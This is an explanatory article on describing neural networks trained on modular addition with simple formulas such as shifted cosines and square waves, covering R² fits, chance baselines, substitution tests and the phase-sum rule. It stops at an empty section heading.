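# Describing trained neural network circuits with simple functions, and how much must be covered to count as an explanation

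## What it means to describe a trained network with a formula

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, most of them multipliers called weights. Training starts from random weights and gradually changes them until the network's outputs match the examples in a dataset. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight and every intermediate value, and that a theory is hard to develop because networks are complex, not because their workings are hidden.

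Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a trained network's weights how it arrives at its answers. They usually study circuits, which are sets of connected parts of a network that together carry out one computation. In some trained circuits, the weights follow a short formula, most famously a shifted cosine wave, so three constants can replace about a hundred weights. The match is rarely perfect, and it often holds for some parts of the network but not others, so it is unclear how much a formula must cover to count as an explanation.

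### A network that adds on a clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. The task suits this kind of research because it is small enough to test every input and regular enough for a network to learn a rule instead of memorizing a table. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained a network that is about as simple as the task allows. With p = 97, there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs of numbers to add, and Gromov typically trained on about half of them and tested on the rest.

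Each of the two numbers enters the network as a one-hot input, a list of 97 entries that are all zero except for a 1 in the position for that number. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds the results to get its preactivation. Because all but two of the inputs are zero, the preactivation is the sum of just two weights. For 30 + 80, a neuron adds its weight for "first number is 30" to its weight for "second number is 80".

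The neuron then applies a fixed function to its preactivation. The most common choice is ReLU, which outputs the preactivation if it is positive and zero otherwise. Gromov's exact derivation squares the preactivation instead, which makes the algebra easier. Each neuron's output is then multiplied by 97 more weights, one for each possible answer. Adding up the results for an answer across all neurons gives that answer's score, called its logit. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit, which for 30 + 80 should be 13. This kind of block, in which every input feeds every neuron and every neuron feeds every output, is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

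### Why a neuron's weights make a curve

Each neuron has 97 weights for the first number, one for each value from 0 to 96. These values have a natural order, so it makes sense to plot them: the number along the bottom, the weight as the height. Before training the plot is a random scatter. After successful training it looks like a wave, close to

u(a) = A cos(2πfa/p + φ)

where a is the number and u(a) is the neuron's weight for it. The amplitude A sets how high the wave rises. The frequency f is how many full waves fit between 0 and p, and the phase φ slides the wave sideways. The frequency is a whole number, since the wave has to join up with itself where 96 wraps around to 0. At whole-number inputs a wave of frequency 96 is also just a wave of frequency 1 with its phase reversed, so p = 97 leaves only 48 different frequencies to choose from.

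The Fourier transform can rewrite any list of numbers, even a random one, as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies, so a wavy plot is not much evidence by itself. These networks are unusual because almost all of a neuron's strength is in a single frequency. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) shows this for a harder version of the task, adding four numbers modulo 47, in a network of 2,944 neurons. The pattern holds in practically every neuron, and each of the 23 available frequencies appears somewhere in the network.

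### Weights, responses and outputs

A formula may describe a network's weights, a neuron's response to different inputs, or the output of the whole network. These are easy to confuse. Gromov's derivation contains all three, so it illustrates the differences well.

A neuron has weights cos(wa + φ₁) for the first number a, cos(wb + φ₂) for the second number b, and cos(wq + φ₃) to each candidate answer q, where w = 2πf/p. Each neuron has its own phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, and the frequency f varies across the layer.

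The neuron's response is the square of its preactivation, and school trigonometry expands it into

(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))² = 1 + ½cos(2wa + 2φ₁) + ½cos(2wb + 2φ₂) + cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

Only one of these terms depends on a + b, so even when the weights are perfect cosines, the response is a mixture of waves, most of which are useless for addition.

The output is the sum of all neurons' responses, each multiplied by that neuron's output weights. The useful term in each response contributes the wave ½cos(w(a + b − q) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃). If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, the phases drop out and this wave peaks at the correct answer, q = a + b (modulo p), in every neuron, whatever its frequency, so the peaks add up. The other waves still have phases that differ between neurons, so they roughly cancel when there are enough neurons.

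Now suppose that the phases do not add up. Each list of weights is still an exact cosine, so checking the lists one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. But if φ₃ is random, the peaks land in different places and the logits are noise. If φ₃ is off by exactly half a turn in every neuron, the correct answer gets the lowest score. A perfect formula for each list of weights therefore does not establish that the network can add.

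In the networks that Gromov trained, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clusters around zero, more tightly with the AdamW optimizer than with plain gradient descent. Gromov's formula has the right shape and phase condition, but it draws φ₁ and φ₂ at random, whereas training tunes them so that the unwanted waves cancel better. This makes the trained networks more accurate than the formula at the same number of neurons.

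The activation function matters too, since the same weights give a different response under ReLU. They still solve the task, but Gromov found that they need more neurons to reach 100% accuracy. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, with ReLU, random input phases and output phases equal to their sum, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. Morwani and colleagues proved a stronger result for squaring neurons, which *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates. Given at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network that maximizes the margin (roughly, the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one) has cosine weights whose phases add up in this way. This partly explains why training would find cosines, not just why they would work.

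A formula can also describe a neuron's responses while leaving its weights largely unspecified. Many networks first turn each number into an embedding, a learned list of values, instead of using one-hot inputs directly. The input a neuron receives from a number then depends on both the embedding and the neuron's own weights, and many different pairs of the two give the same total. The "simple neuron" model in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) is a formula for that total, with one frequency and a separate phase shift for each of the two numbers. Because the model leaves the individual weights open, it applies with or without embeddings.

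We learn the least about how a network works from a formula for its output. The formula a + b modulo p is true of every network that gets all the sums right, including one that stores the whole table. Gromov's networks first memorize their training examples, much like a stored table, and at that stage their weights have no periodic structure. The waves form later, around the time accuracy on unseen sums suddenly jumps, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

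### Measuring the fit

The standard score for how well a formula matches a list of numbers is the share of variance explained, or R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

A formula that hits every number exactly gets 1. One that does no better than guessing the average every time gets 0, and a formula can do worse than that and go negative. Here is an invented neuron from a network that adds modulo 5, compared with the formula 2 cos(2πa/5):

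| Number a | Learned weight | Formula | Residual | Residual squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.62 | −0.32 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −1.62 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 3 | −1.9 | −1.62 | −0.28 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.05 |

The residual is what remains after subtracting the formula from the learned weights, and its squares add up to 0.57. The learned weights average zero, so their squared distances from the mean equal their squares, which add up to 11.06. R² is therefore 1 − 0.57/11.06, or about 0.95.

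That sounds close to complete, but R² works with squares. Take the square root of the missing 5% and the typical residual turns out to be more than a fifth of the typical weight. It also matters how many numbers the formula had to match. With five weights, and with amplitude, frequency and phase all free to vary, a good fit comes cheap. With 97 weights it is much harder to get by luck. (How researchers choose the three constants for a real neuron is a matter for the next section.)

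### Four kinds of coverage

R² measures how much of the *variance* a description covers. Three other measures are also useful: the share of *neurons* the description applies to, how much of the network's *performance* remains when the description replaces the learned numbers (a substitution test), and the share of possible *inputs* on which the description matches what the network does.

These can disagree badly. Imagine a network of 20 neurons that adds modulo 10, so that there are 100 possible sums, and suppose it gets 90 of them right. Eight neurons have large weights that follow cosines exactly. The other twelve have small, irregular weights. A researcher describes the network as eight cosines and nothing else, sets the twelve irregular neurons to zero, and runs it again. The results might look like this:

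| Coverage of | What the researcher counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Share of the variance in all the weights that the eight cosines explain | 95% |
| Neurons | Neurons that follow the formula | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| Performance | Correct answers after substitution, against 90 before | 88, or 98% of the original |
| Inputs | Sums on which both versions give the same answer | 80 of 100, or 80% |

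The substituted network and the original give different answers on twenty sums, a fifth of the inputs. The substituted network gets ten of these wrong that the original got right, and eight right that the original got wrong. Both are wrong on the other two. The number of correct answers therefore falls by only two, which is why the last two rows are consistent.

Because the highest logit determines the answer, a small weight can change it when two candidates are nearly tied. If the eight cosine neurons often produced near-ties that the irregular neurons resolved, performance could be very poor even with the same 95% of the variance explained.

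*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) provides a real case of this kind of disagreement. It studies a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seems to respond to curves at one particular orientation. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and then usually weakly. When the researchers gave every case equal weight, the strong responses, where clear curves dominate, were too rare to show up on the plot. When they weighted each case by how strongly the neuron fired, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They prefer the weighted measure because they think it better approximates the neuron's influence on the rest of the network, which seems reasonable. They attribute the remaining 45% to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Some of it is clearly labeling error, since closer inspection found faint curves that the human labeler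 had missed, but they did not measure how much.

### Where the practice comes from

Neuroscientists fitted cosines to biological neurons long before anyone fitted them to artificial ones. In *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements and Cell Discharge*, Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982) recorded single cells in the motor cortex while monkeys moved an arm in eight directions. They plotted each cell's firing rate against direction (a tuning curve) and fitted a baseline plus a cosine that peaks at the cell's preferred direction. One cell averaged about 32 impulses per second and rose to about 55 for movements near 161°, and the fit had an R² of 0.946. In the visual cortex, Jones and Palmer (1987) fitted Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out under a bell-shaped envelope, to the response profiles of so-called simple cells. They could not statistically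 distinguish the residual, the part the fit left over, from random error. This test is stricter than a high R² because even a small residual can contain a pattern.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues made the best-known early attempt to go beyond fitting in artificial networks. They worked out from InceptionV1's weights how earlier layers build lines and then curves, and used those ideas to write a short program that set some 50,000 weights over five layers to replace the network's curve detectors. The handmade neurons responded much as the natural ones do to synthetic curves of many radii and orientations, but they were less robust to color and texture, so the match held for only some of the inputs the originals can handle.

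### When a good fit is an account

Research on the motor cortex shows that a formula can fit well without agreement on the mechanism behind it. Georgopoulos and colleagues rated the cosine fit adequate (an R² of at least 0.7) for 181 of the 241 directionally tuned cells, or about 75%. Those 181 cells made up 56% of the 323 cells that were active in the task and 30% of the 606 arm-related cells tested. The researchers cautioned that the cells might be tracking the direction of force instead of the direction of movement, since their task partly confounded the two.

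Later experiments left the question open. *Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex* recounts that similar tuning appears when monkeys resist a push without moving the arm, and that a change of posture can alter the tuning. Some researchers therefore suspect that preferred directions are a by-product of muscle control. *From the motor cortex to the movement and back again* presents a model of this kind, in which the tuning results from the geometry of reaching and the dynamics of muscles. Researchers can thus accept the same cosine and still disagree about what the cells are doing.

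Researchers can replace a trained network's learned weights with the formula's values and see how the network behaves, for every possible input if the task is small enough. They can also remove whatever the formula leaves out. But these tests measure different kinds of coverage, and none is obviously the right one. Complete coverage is not a sensible target, because a description that reproduced every weight would be of little use, as Simon and colleagues remark of a map at the full resolution of the world. An explanation must therefore be allowed to leave something out, and whether a good fit also explains how the network works depends on how much it may leave out and by which measure.

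## A one-hidden-layer network described with shifted cosines

Describing a neuron with a shifted cosine requires a frequency, an amplitude and a phase, all of which come from the Fourier transform of the neuron's weights. The method works for any odd p, and for p = 5 the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### Fitting a cosine by hand

The invented neuron from the previous section has weights 2.4, 0.3, −1.2, −1.9 and 0.4 for the numbers 0 to 4. These weights average zero. If they didn't, the first step would be to subtract their mean.

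With p = 5 there are only two possible frequencies, 1 and 2. For each frequency k, multiply every weight u(a) by the value of a cosine wave at that number, add up the products and scale the total by 2/p. Then do the same with a sine wave:

C_k = (2/p) Σ u(a) cos(2πka/p)

S_k = (2/p) Σ u(a) sin(2πka/p)

For frequency 1, the cosine products are 2.40, 0.09, 0.97, 1.54 and 0.12. They add up to 5.12, so C₁ = 0.4 × 5.12 = 2.05. The sine products are 0, 0.29, −0.71, 1.12 and −0.38, which add up to 0.32, so S₁ = 0.13.

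A cosine and a sine of the same frequency always combine into a single shifted cosine. Its amplitude is A_k = √(C_k² + S_k²), and its phase φ_k is the angle whose cosine is C_k/A_k and whose sine is −S_k/A_k. Both frequencies together look like this:

| Frequency | Cosine part C | Sine part S | Amplitude A | Phase φ | Share of A² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.13 | 2.05 | −3.5° | 95.3% |
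| 2 | 0.35 | −0.29 | 0.45 | 39.6° | 4.7% |

Frequency 1 has the larger amplitude, so the fitted formula is 2.05 cos(2πa/5 − 0.06), with the phase now in radians. It does slightly better than the rounder formula in the previous section, 2 cos(2πa/5). The squared errors fall from 0.56 to 0.52, and no other single cosine at either frequency gets them lower. (The previous section's total of 0.57 came from rounding each square before adding.)

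The last column of the table is also the R² of each wave. If you multiply two waves of different frequencies together at each number and add up the products, the total is zero. For that reason the squares of the weights split cleanly into one part per frequency:

Σ u(a)² = (p/2)(A₁² + A₂² + … + A_m²), where m = (p − 1)/2

In the example, 2.5 × (4.217 + 0.207) = 11.06, which matches the total in the previous section. Subtracting the fitted wave removes its own part and leaves the others untouched. The unexplained share is therefore whatever the other frequencies hold, and

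R² = A_k² / (A₁² + A₂² + … + A_m²)

A frequency's power is its squared amplitude, so the R² of the best cosine equals the strongest frequency's share of the total power. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* uses this share as a measure of "sparsity", and Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, computes it for all three of a neuron's lists of weights together, as a "Fourier-energy fraction". Gromov used a related score, the sum of the squared shares. By that score, the trained networks came close to the exact formula but never reached it. Gromov attributed the gap to noise that more data and longer training would reduce.

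### The fit that chance would give

Picking the best of 48 frequencies gives a better fit than picking one blindly, so we need a baseline for R². Suppose the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, as they are in Gromov's networks before training. Then the C_k and S_k are also independent Gaussian numbers with the same spread. The sum of the squares of two such numbers follows an exponential distribution, as does the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays. The powers of the m frequencies are therefore independent exponential variables, and we can choose units in which each averages 1.

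The largest power corresponds to the last atom to decay. With m atoms left, the first decay takes 1/m on average. The next takes 1/(m − 1), and so on until the last atom, which takes 1. The largest power therefore averages

H_m = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

which is the m-th harmonic number. The total power averages m. With exponential waiting times the shares are statistically independent of the total, so the average share of the largest frequency is exactly H_m/m.

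| Modulus p | Frequencies m | Average R² of the best cosine for random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 75% |
| 23 | 11 | 27% |
| 97 | 48 | 9.3% |
| 113 | 56 | 8.2% |

The invented neuron's 95% is less impressive than it looks, because about one in eleven random lists of five weights would do as well. Such a high share is much less likely to arise by chance with 97 weights. With m frequencies, a given frequency takes more than a share x of the power with probability (1 − x)^(m − 1). Two frequencies cannot both take more than half, so the chance that any of the 48 exceeds even half is 48 × 0.5⁴⁷, or about one in three trillion.

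Fits in trained networks are far better than this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) reports that in a related network of 512 neurons, discussed in a later section, the largest frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in most neurons' preactivations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* likewise reports very high R² in the first layer, with better fits in wider networks.

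However, the baseline only rules out a good fit by chance. A list that rises evenly from 0 to 96 doesn't look much like a wave, but its best cosine fit still has an R² of 0.61. Any smoothly changing list can get a moderately high score, so a researcher also needs to examine the residuals and check whether the network still works with the fitted values.

### A network of 100 neurons

After other researchers found cosines in a small transformer, one researcher informally checked whether a plain MLP would learn something similar. The task was addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs. The network had 226 one-hot inputs, 100 ReLU neurons and 113 outputs. It trained on 80% of the pairs, and after 2,000 epochs it was almost perfectly accurate on both those and the remaining 20%.

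The researcher began with the input weights. In each neuron, the weights for the first number and those for the second followed cosines with the same frequency and amplitude but usually different phases. This suggested what the output weights should do. Suppose a neuron's weights are cos(wa + s₁) and cos(wb + s₂). It responds most strongly when both cosines peak, which happens when wa + s₁ and wb + s₂ are both whole turns. Their sum, w(a + b) + s₁ + s₂, is then a whole number of turns too. For the neuron to support the right answer c = a + b, its output weights should therefore peak where wc + s₁ + s₂ is a whole number of turns. In other words, the output phase should equal the sum of the two input phases, as in Gromov's formula. The formula for the whole network is

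score(c) ∝ Σ ReLU(u₁(cos(wa + s₁) + cos(wb + s₂))) × (u₂ cos(wc + s₁ + s₂) + o)

where the sum runs over the neurons. Each neuron has its own frequency (through w), phases s₁ and s₂, amplitudes u₁ and u₂, and a vertical offset o. That makes six constants per neuron in place of 339 learned weights.

The researcher tested three predictions of this formula. The first was that the output weights would follow a cosine with the same frequency as the input weights and a phase equal to s₁ + s₂, and they did so very closely. A neuron with random weights would rarely pass this test, because its three lists of weights would share a best frequency only about once in 3,000 tries, and even then the phases would match only by chance. A separate R² for each list cannot provide this evidence, because it doesn't measure agreement between lists.

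The second prediction was that the fitted cosines could replace the learned weights. The researcher tested this by substituting cosines for the input and output weights of a growing share of the neurons. With more than 90% of the neurons changed this way, the network still got over 80% of the sums right, compared with less than 1% for guessing, so the formula captures most of what those neurons do. But a few neurons still had their learned weights, and accuracy had dropped from close to 100%, so the small differences between weights and cosines clearly matter for some sums.

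Finally, a network built from the formula alone should add without any training. To test this, the researcher drew frequencies and phases at random, set every output phase to the sum of the input phases, and gave all neurons the same amplitudes and no offset. The network was more than 95% accurate with 256 neurons and 100% accurate with 512.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, ran a more systematic version of the last test with p = 97, using 40 sets of random phases at each width:

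| Neurons | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13.2% | 61.5% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 95.6% |
| 96 | 58.5% | 99.7% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 99.97% |
| 192 | 92.2% | 100% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 100% |
| 384 | 99.87% | 100% |
| 512 | 99.99% | 100% |

About 100 ReLU neurons with random phases get roughly 60% of sums right, and a trained network of that size gets nearly all of them. In the replacement experiment, the network with fitted cosines scored between these two, even though its larger modulus made the task somewhat harder. So the fitted phases seem to preserve some of the fine-tuning that training adds, and the rest is probably in the residuals.

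The phase-sum rule also appears in other settings. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports it for a generalized form of modular addition, again with one frequency per neuron and the frequencies almost equally common across the network. *Assign and Add* (2026) compares a neuron from a network trained on a more complicated arithmetic task with Gromov's formula. The neuron's preactivations match the formula almost perfectly over all pairs of numbers, but a single displayed neuron is little evidence about the rest of the layer.

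### Why the waves add up to the right answer

In Gromov's algebra for squaring neurons, the wave in a + b comes from the identity 2 cos x cos y = cos(x + y) + cos(x − y). As the previous section showed, the phase-sum rule then leaves

½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

as the useful part of a neuron's contribution to answer c, with its peak at the right answer for every frequency k.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With p = 97 and k = 1, the answers on either side of the right one get 99.8% of its score. Other frequencies have the same problem with different wrong answers. Adding all 48 frequencies together solves it, because the cosines sum to 48 at the right answer, where each equals 1, and to exactly −½ at any wrong answer.

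To see why, let d be the gap a + b − c and let k run from 0 to p − 1. Unless d is zero, the angles 2πkd/p are spread evenly around a circle, so their cosines sum to zero. The k = 0 term is 1, so the others sum to −1. Frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine, so the sum over one frequency from each pair is −½. For p = 5 and d = 1, the two cosines are 0.31 and −0.81, which sum to −0.50.

The neurons' unwanted waves have random phases, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of neurons, while the sum of the useful waves grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Gromov had no proof for ReLU, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* gives one by averaging a ReLU neuron's contribution over all possible phases. The average is (4/3π²) cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), the same wave as before with a smaller amplitude.

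This also explains why ReLU networks need more neurons. At the right answer, a ReLU neuron contributes 0.135 on average, and Swaroop calculates a variance that corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.48. For a squaring neuron, the same calculation gives an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.03. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 0.28 per ReLU neuron and 0.49 per squaring neuron. Since this ratio grows with the square root of the number of neurons, a ReLU network should need about three times as many. This fits well with Swaroop's figures, in which 32, 64 and 128 squaring neurons perform about as well as 96, 192 and 384 ReLU neurons, respectively.

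The proof for ReLU guarantees only that the formula works for sufficiently large networks, while the experiments show that a few hundred neurons with varied frequencies are enough. At p = 97, the proof's lower bound on the probability of a correct answer stays below zero until the network has almost five billion neurons. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for any choice of frequencies, including the case where every neuron has the same one and the best wrong answer is only 0.2% behind the correct one.

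Gromov's formula can also be adapted to new tasks, which is a good sign that it captures why the network works. Replacing a and b in the input cosines with their squares gives a network that computes a² + b² modulo p with 100% accuracy, as a trained network does. For (a + b)², the output cosine has to use a square root. Most numbers that have a square root modulo p have two, so this version gets only about half the answers right. The same architecture can also learn multiplication, but Gromov had no formula for it.

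### How many noisy neurons it takes

Random phases cancel the unwanted waves only roughly. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network whose phases cancel them more completely. They trained 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 sums modulo 23. The network uses the same input weights for both numbers, so the two input phases are equal and the phase-sum rule makes the output phase twice the input phase. All the neurons followed this doubling rule closely. All 11 frequencies appeared with similar amplitudes, and the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle.

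They describe the network as a majority vote, in which each neuron favors the right answer but adds noise of its own. If neurons square their preactivations, a neuron with phase φ contributes an amount proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first cosine in the brackets is the signal, and it is the same for all neurons with that frequency. The other two are noise that depends on φ. They cancel if the angles 2φ and the angles 4φ each balance around the circle.

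Three neurons with phases of 0°, 120° and 240° are enough to meet this condition. Two are not, because if their doubled phases point in opposite directions, their quadrupled phases point in the same direction. At three neurons per frequency, the total is 33 neurons for p = 23 and 144 for p = 97. A trained network with about 46 neurons per frequency has many more than it needs to meet the condition.

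The factor in front of the brackets does not depend on φ, so no choice of phases can remove it. He and colleagues prove that, with perfectly balanced phases, equal amplitudes and the same number of neurons at each frequency, the scores are proportional to

−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)[c = 2a] + (p/4)[c = 2b]

where each square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. In an online explanation of the work, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of 3 + 7 modulo 23. The right answer, 10, scores 10.5. The answers 6 and 14, which are twice 3 and twice 7, each score 4.75, and everything else scores −1. The right answer always wins, but the network makes two systematic false peaks that a description of it as "adding modulo 23" would miss.

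Sharing weights between the two input numbers causes the false peaks. In Gromov's version, where each number has its own phase, the wave that peaks at 2a is shifted by φ₁ − φ₂. This shift varies from neuron to neuron, so the waves tend to cancel. When the numbers share weights, they have the same phase, so the shift is zero in every neuron and the waves reinforce each other. Two networks with equally good cosine fits can therefore give noticeably different scores to wrong answers.

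To see which conditions matter most, He and colleagues built networks of 128 cosine neurons and measured their loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to the right answer. When the phases were spread around the whole circle, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four and practically zero with all 11. With all frequencies but phases limited to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from giving every answer equal probability. Widening the range to two fifths reduced it to 0.002. Checking only that every neuron was a cosine with the right output phase would not have revealed this difference.

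The theorem does not cover every network that adds in this way. The 100-neuron network in the informal experiment uses 56 frequencies, so it averages fewer than two neurons per frequency, too few to cancel the noise within each one. It still gets nearly every sum right. Either noise from different frequencies partly cancels or training keeps the noise too small to change which output is largest, and He and colleagues' proof does not establish which.

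### From squaring back to ReLU

He and colleagues proved their result for squaring neurons, but their trained network used ReLU. To connect the two, they kept the trained weights and changed only the activation function:

| Activation at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU, as in training | 100% |
| Absolute value | 100% |
| Square | 100% |
| Fourth power | 100% |
| Exponential | 100% |
| Preactivation passed on unchanged | 4.1% |
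| Cube | 3.6% |

With the last two functions, the network does about as well as guessing, which would get 4.3%. This is because ReLU(x) equals ½x + ½|x|, and only the |x| part produces a wave in a + b. The ½x part gives each neuron separate waves for a and b, which cancel across neurons when the phases balance. The absolute value is an even function, meaning that x and −x give the same result. The square is also even, so it can produce the wave in a + b too, but the cube is odd and cannot.

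This is good evidence that the analysis of squaring neurons also applies to wide ReLU networks with balanced phases. It may not apply as well to narrow ones, which have fewer neurons whose ½x parts can cancel. With the eighth power, the network still gets every sum right, but its loss rises from about 0.00000001 to 0.05, so accuracy alone misses some of the change.

### Why training settles on one frequency

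A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency, so something in training has to remove all but one. He and colleagues analyze this for squaring neurons with small starting weights. They show that early in training the neurons barely affect one another, and neither do the different frequencies within a neuron. Each frequency has an input amplitude α, an output amplitude β and a mismatch D, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. Over time t, the amplitudes change at roughly these rates:

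dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

Meanwhile, the mismatch D moves toward zero. Both amplitudes grow fastest when D is near zero, and they grow faster as they get larger, so a small early lead widens. The paper compares this to a lottery in which each frequency draws its ticket at the start. It proves that if all frequencies begin with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest mismatch very probably wins. On this account, the phase-sum rule and the single frequency have the same cause, because a frequency comes to dominate a neuron by aligning its phases.

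*Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives similar equations from statistics of the training examples, such as how often each answer occurs with each first number, without assuming that waves matter. In a small check with p = 7 and 50 neurons, about half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of those neurons. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time, because only three frequencies were available.

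Its larger experiments also show that assigning one frequency to each neuron gives an incomplete description. Weight decay, a standard training rule that continually shrinks all weights, reduced most neurons' weights to almost zero. Only the few neurons with a clear dominant frequency grew. In such a network, the cosines could account for nearly all of the variance while describing only a minority of the neurons.

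Memana proves that the single frequency is not inevitable either, using one ReLU neuron trained alone on the full addition table without weight decay. For every prime p from 5 up, there is a range of starting weights from which the neuron soon stops responding to any input. Its weights then stop changing, with their power divided equally or almost equally among all the frequencies. With p = 97, the best cosine would explain about 2% of the variance, less than the 9% expected of random weights. An appendix adds a case in which the neuron stays active but learns only one entry of the table. These results do not contradict those for wide networks, because a lone neuron cannot learn modular addition. But any explanation of the cosines has to rely on more than the task and the training method, for instance on small starting weights or weight decay.

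Even when one frequency dominates, ReLU neurons do not stay perfect cosines. When He and colleagues initialized ReLU neurons as pure cosines and trained them, weak waves appeared in the input weights at three and five times the original frequency. They calculate that training pushes a neuron toward r times its main frequency about 1/r² as strongly as toward the main frequency. If the amplitudes at the odd multiples ended up in that proportion, the best cosine would still explain 98.6% of the variance, but the residual would have a regular shape. In some ReLU networks, the departure from a cosine is large enough that a square wave describes the weights better.

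## A similar network whose weights look like square waves

A square wave stays at one value for half of each cycle and at the opposite value for the other half. Swaroop found input weights close to this shape in a network with 256 ReLU neurons that adds modulo 97. Most of a neuron's input weights were close to 0.45 or -0.45, and values in between appeared only where the wave changed sign. The output weights did not have these flat stretches. Nearly every neuron had one main frequency, and its output phase was almost exactly the sum of its two input phases, as in the cosine networks.

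The network trained on 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs, with fairly strong weight decay, until it got more than 99.9% of the remaining pairs right. Swaroop repeated this from 15 random starting points. In smaller sets of runs, the plateaus also appeared with seven other moduli and at every width large enough for the network to learn the task well.

### Telling the two shapes apart

Swaroop first measured how strongly one frequency dominates a neuron's input weights. The periodicity score is the largest Fourier amplitude divided by the average amplitude over all frequencies. With p = 97, a perfect cosine scores 48, a perfect square wave about 16 and random weights about 2.4. In networks trained on correct sums, the scores form two clearly separated groups. Swaroop calls neurons that score above 7.5 "structured", and any cutoff from 6 to 9 gives almost the same grouping. About 233 of the 256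 neurons are structured, and the network is still 99.9% accurate when the other neurons' outputs are set to zero.

The periodicity score does not reliably distinguish shapes, since a noisy cosine can easily score 16, the same as a perfect square wave. Swaroop measured shape with a bimodality score, which is higher when a neuron's weights gather at two levels with few values in between. It averaged 0.68 for ReLU networks, 0.38 for GELU and 0.40 for SiLU (both smoothed versions of ReLU), and 0.32 for squaring networks. The plateaus therefore seem to come from ReLU itself, probably from its sharp corner. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best weights are pure cosines, but its proof covers only squaring neurons, so the plateaus do not contradict it.

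### How well a cosine fits a square wave

A square wave of height 1 is a sum of cosines at odd multiples of its frequency:

square(x) = (4/π) (cos x − ⅓ cos 3x + ⅕ cos 5x − …)

The R² of the best cosine is the first wave's share of the total power. The powers are in the proportions 1, 1/9, 1/25 and so on, which add up to π²/8, so the best cosine explains 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance. This would count as an adequate cosine fit by the standard Georgopoulos and colleagues used for cells in the motor cortex, which was an R² of at least 0.7.

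The residual shows that a cosine is the wrong function. The best-fitting cosine is 4/π times as tall as the square wave, so it overshoots by 27% in the middle of each plateau. Toward the ends of the plateau, it falls almost to zero while the square wave is still at full height. This error repeats in every cycle, and almost half of the residual's power is at exactly three times the main frequency. A random residual would have about 2% of its power there.

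The trained weights are between the two shapes. This table gives the strength of the extra waves relative to the main one:

| Weights | Wave at 3× the frequency | Wave at 5× the frequency | R² of the best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cosine | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| He and colleagues' calculation for ReLU | 0.11 | 0.04 | 98.6% |
| Swaroop's wider trained networks | 0.22 | 0.07 | roughly 85% |
| Perfect square wave | 0.33 | 0.20 | 81% |

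(The 85% is an estimate that allows for weak noise at all the other frequencies.)

Swaroop calculated each neuron's mean squared deviation from a square wave and from a cosine with the best possible amplitude, then subtracted the cosine's error from the square wave's. A negative difference means the square wave fits better. In all 15 networks, the difference was significantly lower for structured neurons than for unstructured ones. But it averaged +0.033 for the unstructured neurons, so it could be lower for the structured ones even if a cosine fitted them slightly better.

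The extra waves suggest that the contest is close. If they line up as they do in a square wave, the best square wave beats the best cosine only when

r₃/3 + r₅/5 + r₇/7 + … > 0.111

where r₃ is the relative strength of the wave at three times the main frequency, and so on. The averages in the table contribute 0.087, and the weaker waves at higher multiples may or may not supply the rest. "Square wave" is a fair description of the plateaus, but as a formula for all 97 weights it may be no more accurate than a cosine.

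### Networks built from square waves

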